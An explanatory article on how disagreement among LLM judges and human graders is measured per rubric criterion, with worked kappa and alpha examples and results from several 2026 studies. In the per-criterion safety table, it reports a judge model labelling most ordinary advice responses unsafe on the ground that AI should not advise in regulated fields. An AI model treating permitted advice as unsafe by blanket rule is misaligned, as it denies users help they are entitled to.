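# Disagreement between judges scoring AI outputs on several criteria, and how it is resolved

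## Rubrics, judges and the measures of agreement

Much of what a language model writes, such as a summary of a report, medical advice or a reply to an angry customer, has no single correct answer that a program could check. A reader has to judge how good it is. Since about 2023, developers have increasingly given that job to an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted or trained to score another model's output. People still do some of the scoring. A *human grader* is any person, expert or not, who scores outputs with the same or a similar rubric.

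Evaluators usually score an AI answer on several dimensions, such as accuracy, completeness, tone and safety, because an answer can do well on one and badly on another. Each dimension is a *criterion*. The *rubric* is the written list of criteria, with the scale and instructions for each. An *item* is one output to be scored, together with the prompt that produced it.

Two judges given the same items and the same rubric will often return different scores. The difference may be slight on one criterion and nearly total on another. Counting matches is not enough to measure it, as the examples below show. Agreement between judges does not show that either is right, because two models that learned from similar text can share a mistake. Researchers use the same statistics to measure how well judges agree with each other and how well they agree with competent humans.

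### From one verdict to a rubric

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) places two papers from 2023 near the beginning of the field. MT-Bench, by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, is a set of questions for chatbots with a method for using a strong model to judge the answers. The judge gives one overall verdict, typically on which of two answers is better. In G-Eval, by Yang Liu and colleagues, the judge reasons through written evaluation steps and then scores one named quality at a time, such as the coherence of a summary.

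The survey sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, the judge scores each dimension separately, often from 1 to 5. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes/no proposition, so the judge decides only whether the answer does something, not how well. An atomic rubric for a medical answer might include "tells the user to seek emergency care" and "gives the correct maximum dose".

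Many real rubrics mix these formats. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to grade German students' written answers. Its rubric for economics tasks has yes/no criteria, a 0–3 scale for coherence and a 0–4 count of arguments. It also has a filter that gives every other criterion the lowest value if a grader decides that the student did not engage seriously with the task. Rules like this affect measured agreement, because one disagreement about the filter turns into disagreement on every criterion.

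Judges can differ over only one boundary on a yes/no criterion but over four on a 1-to-5 scale, so two judges with the same opinion of an answer may still call it "good" and "very good". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the judge Gemini-3-Flash with *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric scoring, by comparing its scores with reference labels on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On factual accuracy, the one yes/no criterion, the judge matched the label 87% of the time. On the four graded criteria, which included helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, but came within one step 85% to 93% of the time. Because only one criterion was yes/no, these results can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the subject being judged.

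Coarser scales can have drawbacks. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on the tool calls of AI agents, let them answer 0, 0.5 or 1. When it collapsed these three levels to two, the new ranking of judges had a correlation of only 0.03 with the old one. The conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, which favoured judges that often answered 0.5, so another rule might have changed the ranking less. Finer scales have drawbacks too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that LLM judges matched humans most closely on the 0–5 scale.

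### The prompt and the table it fills

A judge's prompt normally contains the user's original request, the answer, one or more criteria with their scales, and a required output format. Some prompts add a reference answer or a few scored examples. Autorubric's default prompt for a yes/no criterion requires one of three verdicts (met, unmet, cannot assess) and a one- or two-sentence explanation that quotes the answer. It also instructs the judge not to let the answer's overall quality influence the verdict.

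That instruction makes most sense under *separate scoring*, where each criterion gets its own model call. Autorubric works this way, so one item takes twelve calls with three judges and four criteria. *Joint scoring* puts all the criteria into one call, so the same item takes three, but a judge that has just rated an answer unhelpful may let that affect its next verdict (a form of *halo*). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used joint scoring. Each of its six judges received a single prompt with six yes/no questions about a response and gave a one-line explanation for each answer.

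The scores form a three-dimensional table of items, judges and criteria. A hundred items, three judges and four criteria make 1,200 scores. Some cells may be empty because a judge returned "cannot assess" or an unreadable reply. To measure agreement on tone, a researcher takes only the tone scores, with one row per item and one column per judge, including any human graders.

### Four patterns of disagreement

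The judges below score six items from 1 to 5 on one criterion. Each of the other rows differs from Judge B's row in one way.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B (comparison) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge A: constant offset | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge C: different spread | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Judge D: different ranking | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
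| Judge E: random variation, run 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge E: random variation, run 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If judge A gives every answer exactly one point more than judge B, the two rank the answers in the same order and differ only in *severity*, the tendency to score low. Subtracting one point from A's scores removes the disagreement.

Judge C has the same average and ordering as B but uses the ends of the scale, while B stays near the middle. Rescaling fixes this too, provided the judge with the narrower range still gives different items different scores, which often isn't the case. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compared two ways of answering research questions from documents, used two judges on a 1–10 scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the wiki system's answers were near 10 on all four criteria, while GPT-5.4's ranged between 6 and 9.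 When nearly every answer gets a 10, no formula can recover which one the judge preferred. On one criterion, the two judges' rankings showed essentially no agreement, although this estimate is rough because only 26 answers were scored.

Judge D gives each score as often as B does, but to different items. B rates item 1 among the worst, while D rates it among the best. No rescaling would make their scores agree. The two judges may understand the criterion differently, or one may be missing something that the other sees.

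Judge E gave different scores on two runs over the same six items, and each run differs from B on two of them. Averaging the two runs raises the correlation with B from 0.75 for either run alone to 0.87. A single run would not have revealed this pattern, because one run's noisy scores look much like mild disagreement about ranking. Real judges usually show several such patterns at once.

### Exact agreement and correlation

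*Exact agreement* is the share of items on which two judges give the same score:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{number of items with identical scores}}{\text{number of items}}$$

Exact agreement between judges A and B is 0 out of 6. This statistic is easy to explain, but it treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference and doesn't correct for matches that would happen by chance. Many researchers also report *within-one agreement*, the share of items on which the scores differ by at most one point, which is 100% for A and B.

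*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two judges' scores for item $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. The formula subtracts each judge's average and divides by each judge's spread, so differences in average or spread don't affect the result. A and B never agree on a score, but their correlation is exactly 1, as is the correlation between B and C. Spearman correlation, which is computed on ranks, also ignores these differences.

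This matters when a score has an absolute meaning, such as "safe enough to release". *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a judge that consistently scores 0.3 points below humans on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the human scores is 0.95, but its kappa (the chance-corrected statistic explained below) is only 0.45. Han and colleagues also tested 54 real judges on 1,994 answers. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of those passed a second test, which compared their kappa with the kappa between humans.

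Correlation also depends on how varied the items are. If all the answers are about equally good, small random differences account for most of the variation in scores and $r$ falls, even if the judges are just as careful. *M-GATE* (2026) is a multilingual benchmark that reports exact agreement, within-one agreement, correlation and alpha together. It warns about this effect and holds that agreement within a narrow band of scores does not show whether a judge is valid.

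### Cohen's kappa, plain and weighted

Two judges who hand out scores at random will still match sometimes. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\, p_{2k}$$

The term $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is the sum, over every possible score $k$, of the share of items to which judge 1 gives $k$ multiplied by the share to which judge 2 gives $k$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the judges agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

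Judge A gives 3, 4 and 5 to a third of the items each, and judge B does the same with 2, 3 and 4. Only 3 and 4 occur in both lists, so $p_e = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{9}$. Observed agreement is 0, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0 - 2/9}{1 - 2/9} = -\frac{2}{7} \approx -0.29$$

The same twelve numbers therefore produce a correlation of 1 and a kappa below zero, and both results are correct. Plain kappa ignores the order of the scores, so it treats a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. This is appropriate for unordered categories, such as "too brief", "too verbose" and "just right", but not for a 1-to-5 scale.

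*Quadratically weighted kappa* repairs this by charging each disagreement the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that got an $i$ from one judge and a $j$ from the other, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A and B always differ by one point, so the numerator is 1. The denominator is the average squared difference over the nine equally likely pairings of A's three scores with B's. The squared differences sum to 21, so the average is 7/3. Weighted kappa is therefore $1 - \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.57$.

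Quadratic weighting can make a judge look better than it is. On helpfulness, the judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test got a weighted kappa of 0.625 with exact agreement of only 38%. The confusion matrix shows that the judge called 31 of the 34 answers with the reference label "moderately helpful" "very helpful". Quadratic weights penalize these near misses only lightly, but they make the judge almost useless for separating moderately helpful answers from very helpful ones.

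### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two judges, and so does its weighted version. With more, researchers either average kappa over all the pairs or use *Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between scores that different judges gave to the same item. $D_e$ is the average distance between any two scores in the whole pool, whatever item they belong to. The researcher chooses the distance to fit the scale. For categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise; for interval scores, it is the squared difference; and for ordinal scores, it depends on how many of the pooled scores lie between the two.

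For A and B with interval distance, $D_o$ is 1. The pool holds twelve scores (two 2s, four 3s, four 4s and two 5s), and the squared difference between two of them averages 2, so $\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{2} = 0.50$. This is a little below weighted kappa because the two statistics define chance differently. Chance agreement in kappa is calculated from each judge's own distribution of scores. Alpha pools all the scores as if the judges were interchangeable, so a constant offset between judges lowers alpha more.

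Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice for panels because it works with any number of judges and allows missing scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) computed it over five judges separately for each criterion, using ordinal distance for 3- and 5-point scales and nominal distance for yes/no criteria.

Measured agreement depends on how the distance between scores is defined. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) studied a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. Three people scored each reply from 0 to 2. On correctness, they were unanimous on 55.8% of the replies, and the ordinal alpha was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa, a multi-rater relative of Cohen's, was lower on the same scores because it treats all disagreements as equally large, and the raters often split between 1 and 2.

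The next table applies all of these statistics to the invented judges above, each against judge B.

| Judge | Exact agreement | Pearson $r$ | Kappa | Weighted kappa | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, constant offset | 0% | 1.00 | −0.29 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| C, different spread | 33% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| D, different ranking | 33% | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| E, random variation (run 1) | 67% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

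C and D match B equally often, yet C ranks the items in the same order as B, while D's ranking is slightly negatively correlated with B's. C and E have nearly the same weighted kappa, though C needs rescaling and E needs repeated runs. No single column is enough to distinguish all four judges. Printing each judge's average and standard deviation beside the agreement figures helps identify A, whose average is one point higher than B's, and C, whose standard deviation is twice as large.

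### When failures are rare

Safety criteria and many checklist items have a feature that the six-item example lacks: almost everything passes. Suppose two judges each fail 5 of 100 items, and no item fails with both. They agree on the other 90, so exact agreement is 90%. By chance they would both pass an item with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both fail it with probability 0.05 × 0.05, which adds up to 0.905. Kappa is then

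$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

For someone who wants to find unsafe answers, kappa is less misleading than the 90% agreement rate. At least one judge flagged ten items as unsafe, and the judges disagreed on all ten. The 90% agreement comes entirely from easy cases that every judge passed.

A judge can reach high agreement by never failing anything. If one judge fails 5 of 100 items and another passes them all, they agree 95% of the time but their kappa is 0. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar result when they used Gemini-3-Flash to grade chemistry exam answers and compared its grades with human marks. On one criterion that nearly all students satisfied, accuracy was 93.1% and kappa was 0.00. They point out that a judge could reach that accuracy by marking every answer as correct.

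Kappa has its own weakness in this situation, because a few items can change it greatly. If the two judges who fail 5 items each had failed four of the same items, exact agreement would rise from 90% to 98%, and kappa from −0.05 to 0.79. Small samples make this worse. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for the form of summaries, although the raters matched exactly on 78.6% of them and never differed by more than a point. The sample was only 28 legal issues, so the negative kappa comes from six one-point differences and is weak evidence that the raters disagreed.

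It makes sense to look at the failures themselves. A single sentence such as "Each judge failed five items, and they had none in common" is more informative than either statistic.

### The gap across 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how far exact agreement and kappa diverge. They ran 21 LLM judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges chose the better of two answers rather than scoring separate criteria, and the researchers compared each choice with the benchmark's label.

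On MT-Bench, exact agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 percentage points (range 33.8 to 41.3). The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was 23.7 points on JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct answer, and 10.2 points on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between exact agreement and kappa to chance agreement. This explains the gap on RewardBench, where GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels 94.0% of the time. If chance agreement is one half, kappa should be 0.88, and they report 0.879. It does not explain the gap on MT-Bench, where a human label can be "first", "second" or "tie" and they put chance agreement at about one third. An exact agreement of 0.85 would then give a kappa of about 0.78, but nearly all the judges got 0.5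 or less.

Ties are the likelier explanation for most of the MT-Bench gap. Norman and colleagues computed exact agreement only on comparisons where the human had picked a winner, whereas kappa appears to cover all comparisons. Rarely declaring a tie would therefore lower a judge's kappa considerably without affecting its exact agreement. The 38.6-point gap is a useful warning about published numbers, since readers do take "85% agreement" for near-perfect judging, but it is a poor estimate of how much agreement is due to chance. When two agreement figures for the same judge differ widely, it helps to check whether they cover the same items.

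### Which statistics to report

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend unweighted kappa for yes/no criteria and unordered categories, and quadratically weighted kappa for ordered levels. For ordered scales, they also suggest reporting within-one agreement. They caution that weighted and unweighted kappas are not directly comparable, so a weighted kappa of 0.719 for naturalness and an unweighted kappa of 0.642 for factual accuracy do not show that the judge is better at naturalness.

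Norman and colleagues want a chance-corrected statistic reported beside every exact-agreement figure, with the corrected one as the main result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also ask for both. They call the chance-corrected figure essential because raw agreement alone can greatly overstate how consistent the judges are, and they keep the raw figure as an additional check because alpha and kappa can drop sharply when one label dominates, even if the judges rarely differ. The rare-failure examples support this recommendation. When kappa is low but raw agreement is high, the judges may detect nothing in common, or the sample may have contained very little to detect, and readers need the counts to tell which.

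*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, is a good example of choosing statistics to suit their use. It reports rank correlation because its users want to order systems, mean absolute error because correlation does not reveal a constant offset, and kappa for the single pass/fail threshold in German exam grading. It also reports how reliable the human reviewers are, which readers need to know to interpret the other figures.

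### Why each criterion needs its own figure

Agreement computed only on the total score can miss disagreements on individual criteria, because opposite disagreements cancel. For example, on a rubric with four yes/no criteria, one judge might pass an answer on accuracy and tone and fail it on completeness and safety, while another does the reverse. Both give the answer 2 out of 4, even though they disagree on every criterion.

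Pooling verdicts from all the criteria into one kappa can give a high value even when the judges agree no more than chance on each criterion. For example, if two judges each pass 95% of items on one criterion and 5% on another, choosing the items independently at random, kappa is 0 within each criterion. When the verdicts are pooled, the judges still agree 90.5% of the time, but half of all verdicts are now passes, so chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.81. The pooled kappa is high only because both judges pass far more items on the first criterion than on the second.

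Criteria differ this much in real data. The table gives Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results for English responses, with six judges and six yes/no criteria. "Advice" covers 300 responses to requests such as financial advice or automated decisions about a person, and "overt harm" covers 56 responses to requests involving violence, crime and the like.

| Criterion | Advice: overlap | Advice: alpha | Overt harm: overlap | Overt harm: alpha |
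|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

In the helpfulness row, overlap is practically the same in both groups, but alpha is 0.19 for the advice items and 0.78 for the others. Nearly every advice response was labelled helpful, so judges were likely to match by chance. On the same items, the judges matched less often on whether the response explained itself, but alpha for that criterion is much higher. The near-zero alpha for safety is partly due to Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice responses unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly passed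 them. An average over the six rows would have hidden both the low agreement on safety and its source.

Agreement between judges and people shows the same spread across criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) deals with chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Its three judges had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with the human consensus, but the values for its seven individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test, the pooled kappa over 27 criteria was 0.593, while the plain average of the 27 separate kappas is about 0.52. The highest, 0.932, was for a criterion that checks whether the answer includes a statement about nuclear charge. The lowest, −0.385, was for a criterion that gives credit for a partial explanation, which the judge repeatedly awarded where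 the human grader had not.

Reporting agreement by criterion makes each figure less precise, because it rests on fewer scores. The chemistry kappas come from about 30 answers each, and for two criteria with a kappa of 0.473, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1. A study with 30 items can show that a judge fails badly on one criterion, but it is too small to rank the remaining criteria.

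## How closely LLM judges match human graders on each criterion

An LLM judge's agreement with human graders is hard to interpret without knowing how well the graders agree with each other. A kappa of 0.5 between the judge and the graders on tone is poor if the graders reach 0.8 among themselves, but ordinary if they also reach 0.5.

Graders often disagree on the criteria that developers give to LLM judges. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-analysed three benchmarks from software engineering:

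- Three people scored each of 1,163 short summaries of code from 1 to 5 on content adequacy, conciseness and fluency.
- Six volunteers scored 400 commit messages (the notes in which programmers describe a change to code) from 0 to 4 on how well they convey what changed and why.
- Nine computer science students scored 124 pieces of Java code from 1 to 5 for readability.

All three graders gave a summary the same score 30% to 64% of the time, depending on the criterion and the programming language. All six volunteers agreed on only 8.5% of the commit messages for "what" and 21% for "why". Krippendorff's alpha among the students was 0.23 for readability.

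### The limit that human disagreement sets

Disagreement among human graders limits how closely any judge can agree with them. Suppose three graders apply a yes/no criterion to 100 items and split two to one on 30 of them. Two graders picked at random then agree on 80% of the items on average. A judge that always sides with the majority still disagrees with one grader on each split item, so its average agreement with individual graders is 90%, the highest possible. A judge at 85% is therefore five points below the maximum, and it agrees with the graders more often than they agree with each other.

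Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Under their measure, the optimal judge gives the majority vote when scores are categories and the mean when they are numbers.

A judge that matches the majority vote on every item isn't necessarily a perfect judge of quality, because three different graders might have reached the opposite majority on some of the 30 disputed items.

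### Why an averaged reference flatters the judge

Many studies measure a judge's agreement with the mean, median or majority vote of several graders, then compare it with the agreement between individual graders. This comparison unfairly favors the judge, because combining scores cancels part of each grader's random error and gives a less noisy target than any single grader's scores.

A small model shows the size of the effect. Let each human score be the sum of a quality that all graders perceive and a personal error, each with variance 1. Two graders then correlate at 0.50. A grader's correlation with the mean of $n$ other graders is

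$$r_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,(1 + 1/n)}}$$

which is 0.58 for two others and 0.61 for three. A judge exactly as good as one of these graders would get 0.61 against the mean of three. It would seem to beat the humans, who reach only 0.50 with each other.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real scores in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. On the task quality criterion, the average correlation between a judge and a single grader was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two graders. The same judges' correlation with the mean of three graders was 0.519, which would have placed them above the 0.474 between graders.

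### The matched human baseline

The remedy is to give a human the same kind of target as the judge. He and colleagues start from the comparison that earlier studies made, which they call the *raw gap*:

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = \alpha_{HH} - \alpha_{J}$$

Here $\alpha_{HH}$ is Krippendorff's alpha among the human graders, and $\alpha_J$ is alpha between the judge and the graders' median. A positive gap means that the graders agree with each other more than the judge agrees with their median.

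To get the *matched human baseline*, they hold out one grader and pair that grader's score on each item with the median of the other graders' scores. They repeat this for every grader and compute one alpha, $\alpha_{\text{ref}}$, over all the pairs. The *matched gap* is

$$\Delta_{\text{match}} = \alpha_{\text{ref}} - \alpha_{J}$$

On readability, the judge Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median, while a held-out grader had 0.40. The judge was behind by 0.12, although with 124 items this gap is not statistically significant. Comparing the judge's alpha with the graders' alpha with each other, which was 0.23, makes the judge seem ahead by 0.05.

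The match is not exact, because the judge is compared with the median of all the graders and a held-out human with the median of one fewer. This matters most for the code summaries, where holding one grader out leaves only two, and the median of two scores removes little noise. He and colleagues therefore add a *pairwise gap*, which uses individual graders' scores instead of medians. They compute alpha for every pair of graders and for the judge paired with each grader, then subtract the judge's average alpha from the graders' average. Over all items, the pairwise gap differs from the matched gap by at most 0.07 on every criterion.

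The table shows alpha over all items. For each benchmark, the "original judge" is the model that agreed most closely with human graders in the study that released it: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. The other models received the same published prompts.

| Criterion | Graders with each other | Held-out grader | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
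|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
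| Commit message, what | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judges score 0.03 to 0.30 below the held-out grader in every row. The newer models also score below it, and none of them beats the original judge in more than four of the nine rows. CodeVisionary, a method in which several model agents negotiate a score, was just as uneven, scoring above the held-out grader on readability (0.52 against 0.40) but only 0.02 on the fluency of Java summaries.

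Alpha falls when a model scores summaries lower than people do, even if it ranks them the same way. The original studies also chose their best judge after comparing several, which gives that judge an advantage on the same items. These results therefore don't show that newer models understand code summaries less well than GPT-4-turbo.

### Items that the graders dispute

He and colleagues also group the items by how closely the graders agreed. For summaries, all three graders gave the same score in the high-consensus group, two of the three agreed in the partial group, and all three differed in the low group. For commit messages, the groups depend on the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores (0, 1, or at least 2). The readability groups use a looser rule because the nine student graders almost never all agree.

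On the face of it, GPT-4-turbo judges disputed summaries far better than people do. In the low group for content adequacy, its alpha with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, compared with 0.02 and −0.02 for the held-out grader.

Most of that impression comes from how the researchers selected the items. They included only items on which the graders' scores were spread out, so a low scorer is compared with a higher median from the other graders, and vice versa. If a summary's scores are 2, 3 and 4, for example, the grader who gave 2 is compared with a median of 3.5, and the grader who gave 4 with a median of 2.5. The judge's score played no part in the selection, so the selection doesn't push it away from the median.

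To measure this effect, He and colleagues used one of the three human graders as the judge. They counted a summary as contested when the other two graders disagreed, and scored the human judge against those two. The human judge beat the baseline by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python summaries. On the same summaries and against the same two graders, GPT-4-turbo beat the baseline by only 0.26 and 0.30, so an ordinary grader would have looked even more superhuman than the model.

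Six people graded the commit messages, which allows another control. On the disputed "why" items, GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63, against 0.40 among the graders. The held-out grader reached 0.57, which reduces GPT-4's lead to 0.06, and that is not significant. He and colleagues then divided the graders into two groups of three, using one group to sort the items and the other to score the judge and the held-out humans. The lead averaged 0.03 over all 20 choices of the sorting group. GPT-4 still has a significant lead of 0.07 in the pairwise comparison, but that comparison uses the original sorting, so selection could explain this lead too.

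The way items are selected inflates human agreement in the high-consensus group. If an item is included because every grader gave it the same score, a held-out grader necessarily matches the others, and $\alpha_{\text{ref}}$ is 1.00. When He and colleagues sorted the commit messages using only the other five graders' scores, the held-out grader's alpha on unanimous items fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly below both. This is better evidence of a real shortfall than any result on disputed items, because five people had independently given each unanimous item the same score.

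For comparisons that need a single number, He and colleagues propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement*:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - H_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - H_i)$$

For item $i$, $H_i$ is the average distance between two graders' scores, and $J_i$ is the average distance between the judge's score and a grader's. $R_i$ is the expected distance between a grader's score and a random score drawn from the benchmark's distribution of human scores. A judge that does no better than random gets 0, and one as close to the graders as they are to each other gets 1. An item with scores of 1, 3 and 5 will usually get no weight, because the graders are further apart than random scores would be. On the "why" criterion, the low-consensus items make up 50% of the messages but only 17% of the weight.

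By this measure, GPT-4 gets 0.75 on "what" and 0.87 on "why", while Claude Opus 4.8 gets 0.79 and 0.76. On readability, most judges fall between 0.6 and 1.1, and their intervals overlap widely. The students agreed so little that their scores are little help in telling good judges from poor ones.

### The alternative annotator test

A matched gap shows how far a judge falls short but not whether the shortfall is acceptable. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes/no answer to that question. It needs at least three graders and, in their experience, 50 to 100 items.

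The test holds out each grader in turn. On every item, it compares how close the judge and the held-out grader $j$ come to the remaining graders. Closeness is the share of exact matches for categories, and for numerical scores it is the (negative) root mean squared error. Let $\rho_j^J$ be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as grader $j$, and $\rho_j^H$ the share on which grader $j$ is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge "wins" against grader $j$ if a paired t-test supports

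$$\rho_j^J > \rho_j^H - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ is included because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for expert graders, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the graders, after a correction for running several tests at once.

Suppose the judge is closer on 25 of 100 items, the held-out grader is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Then $\rho_j^J$ is 0.70 and $\rho_j^H$ is 0.75. With the allowance for experts, the t statistic is about −2.0 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.02, so the judge wins. With the allowance for crowd workers, t is about −0.7 and the judge does not win. A judge can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. The same scores can also pass or fail depending on how expensive those people are.

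Passing the test supports using the judge instead of recruiting another grader from the same pool, but only for the same criterion and the same kind of item. It doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are correct. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a weak judge look good by comparing it with weak graders, and they want every report of the test to include how much the human graders agreed with each other.

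One study tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries. Results also varied by criterion within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the ten criteria.

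Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the idea to data in which different people score different items. Their test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human scores for each and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if alpha for the mixed group is reliably no more than a small margin below alpha for the all-human group. The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement:

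$$\varepsilon = 0.1\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

If the graders' alpha is 0.60, the mixed group may lose 0.04. If it is 0.90, it may lose only 0.01.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompting method. Omar and colleagues checked the test itself on an image dataset that comes with correct labels. Eight of the nine model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

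Passing the test means little when the human graders barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A pass can also hide disagreement with a particular group of graders. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when compared with all the graders together, but only Gemma-3-12B passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx graders.

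### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

Mukherjee and colleagues compared agreement among LLM judges, among human graders, and between the two groups on the same items. Their main dataset has 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people scored each answer, as did five models without extra training: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama-3.3-70B.

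The rubric has three criteria. Task quality (0–2) covers whether an answer meets the task's verifiable requirements, linguistic acceptability (0–2) covers whether it reads as natural to a native speaker, and hallucination (yes/no) covers whether it contains unsupported content. Mukherjee and colleagues class only task quality as objective. All the correlations below are between individual raters, so none is raised by comparing a rater with an average of several raters' scores.

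| Criterion | Judge with judge | Human with human | Judge with human | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On linguistic acceptability, LLM judges agree with each other about as much as human graders do. But they agree with human graders only 58% as well as human graders agree with each other, so their consensus largely reflects something other than what the humans agree on.

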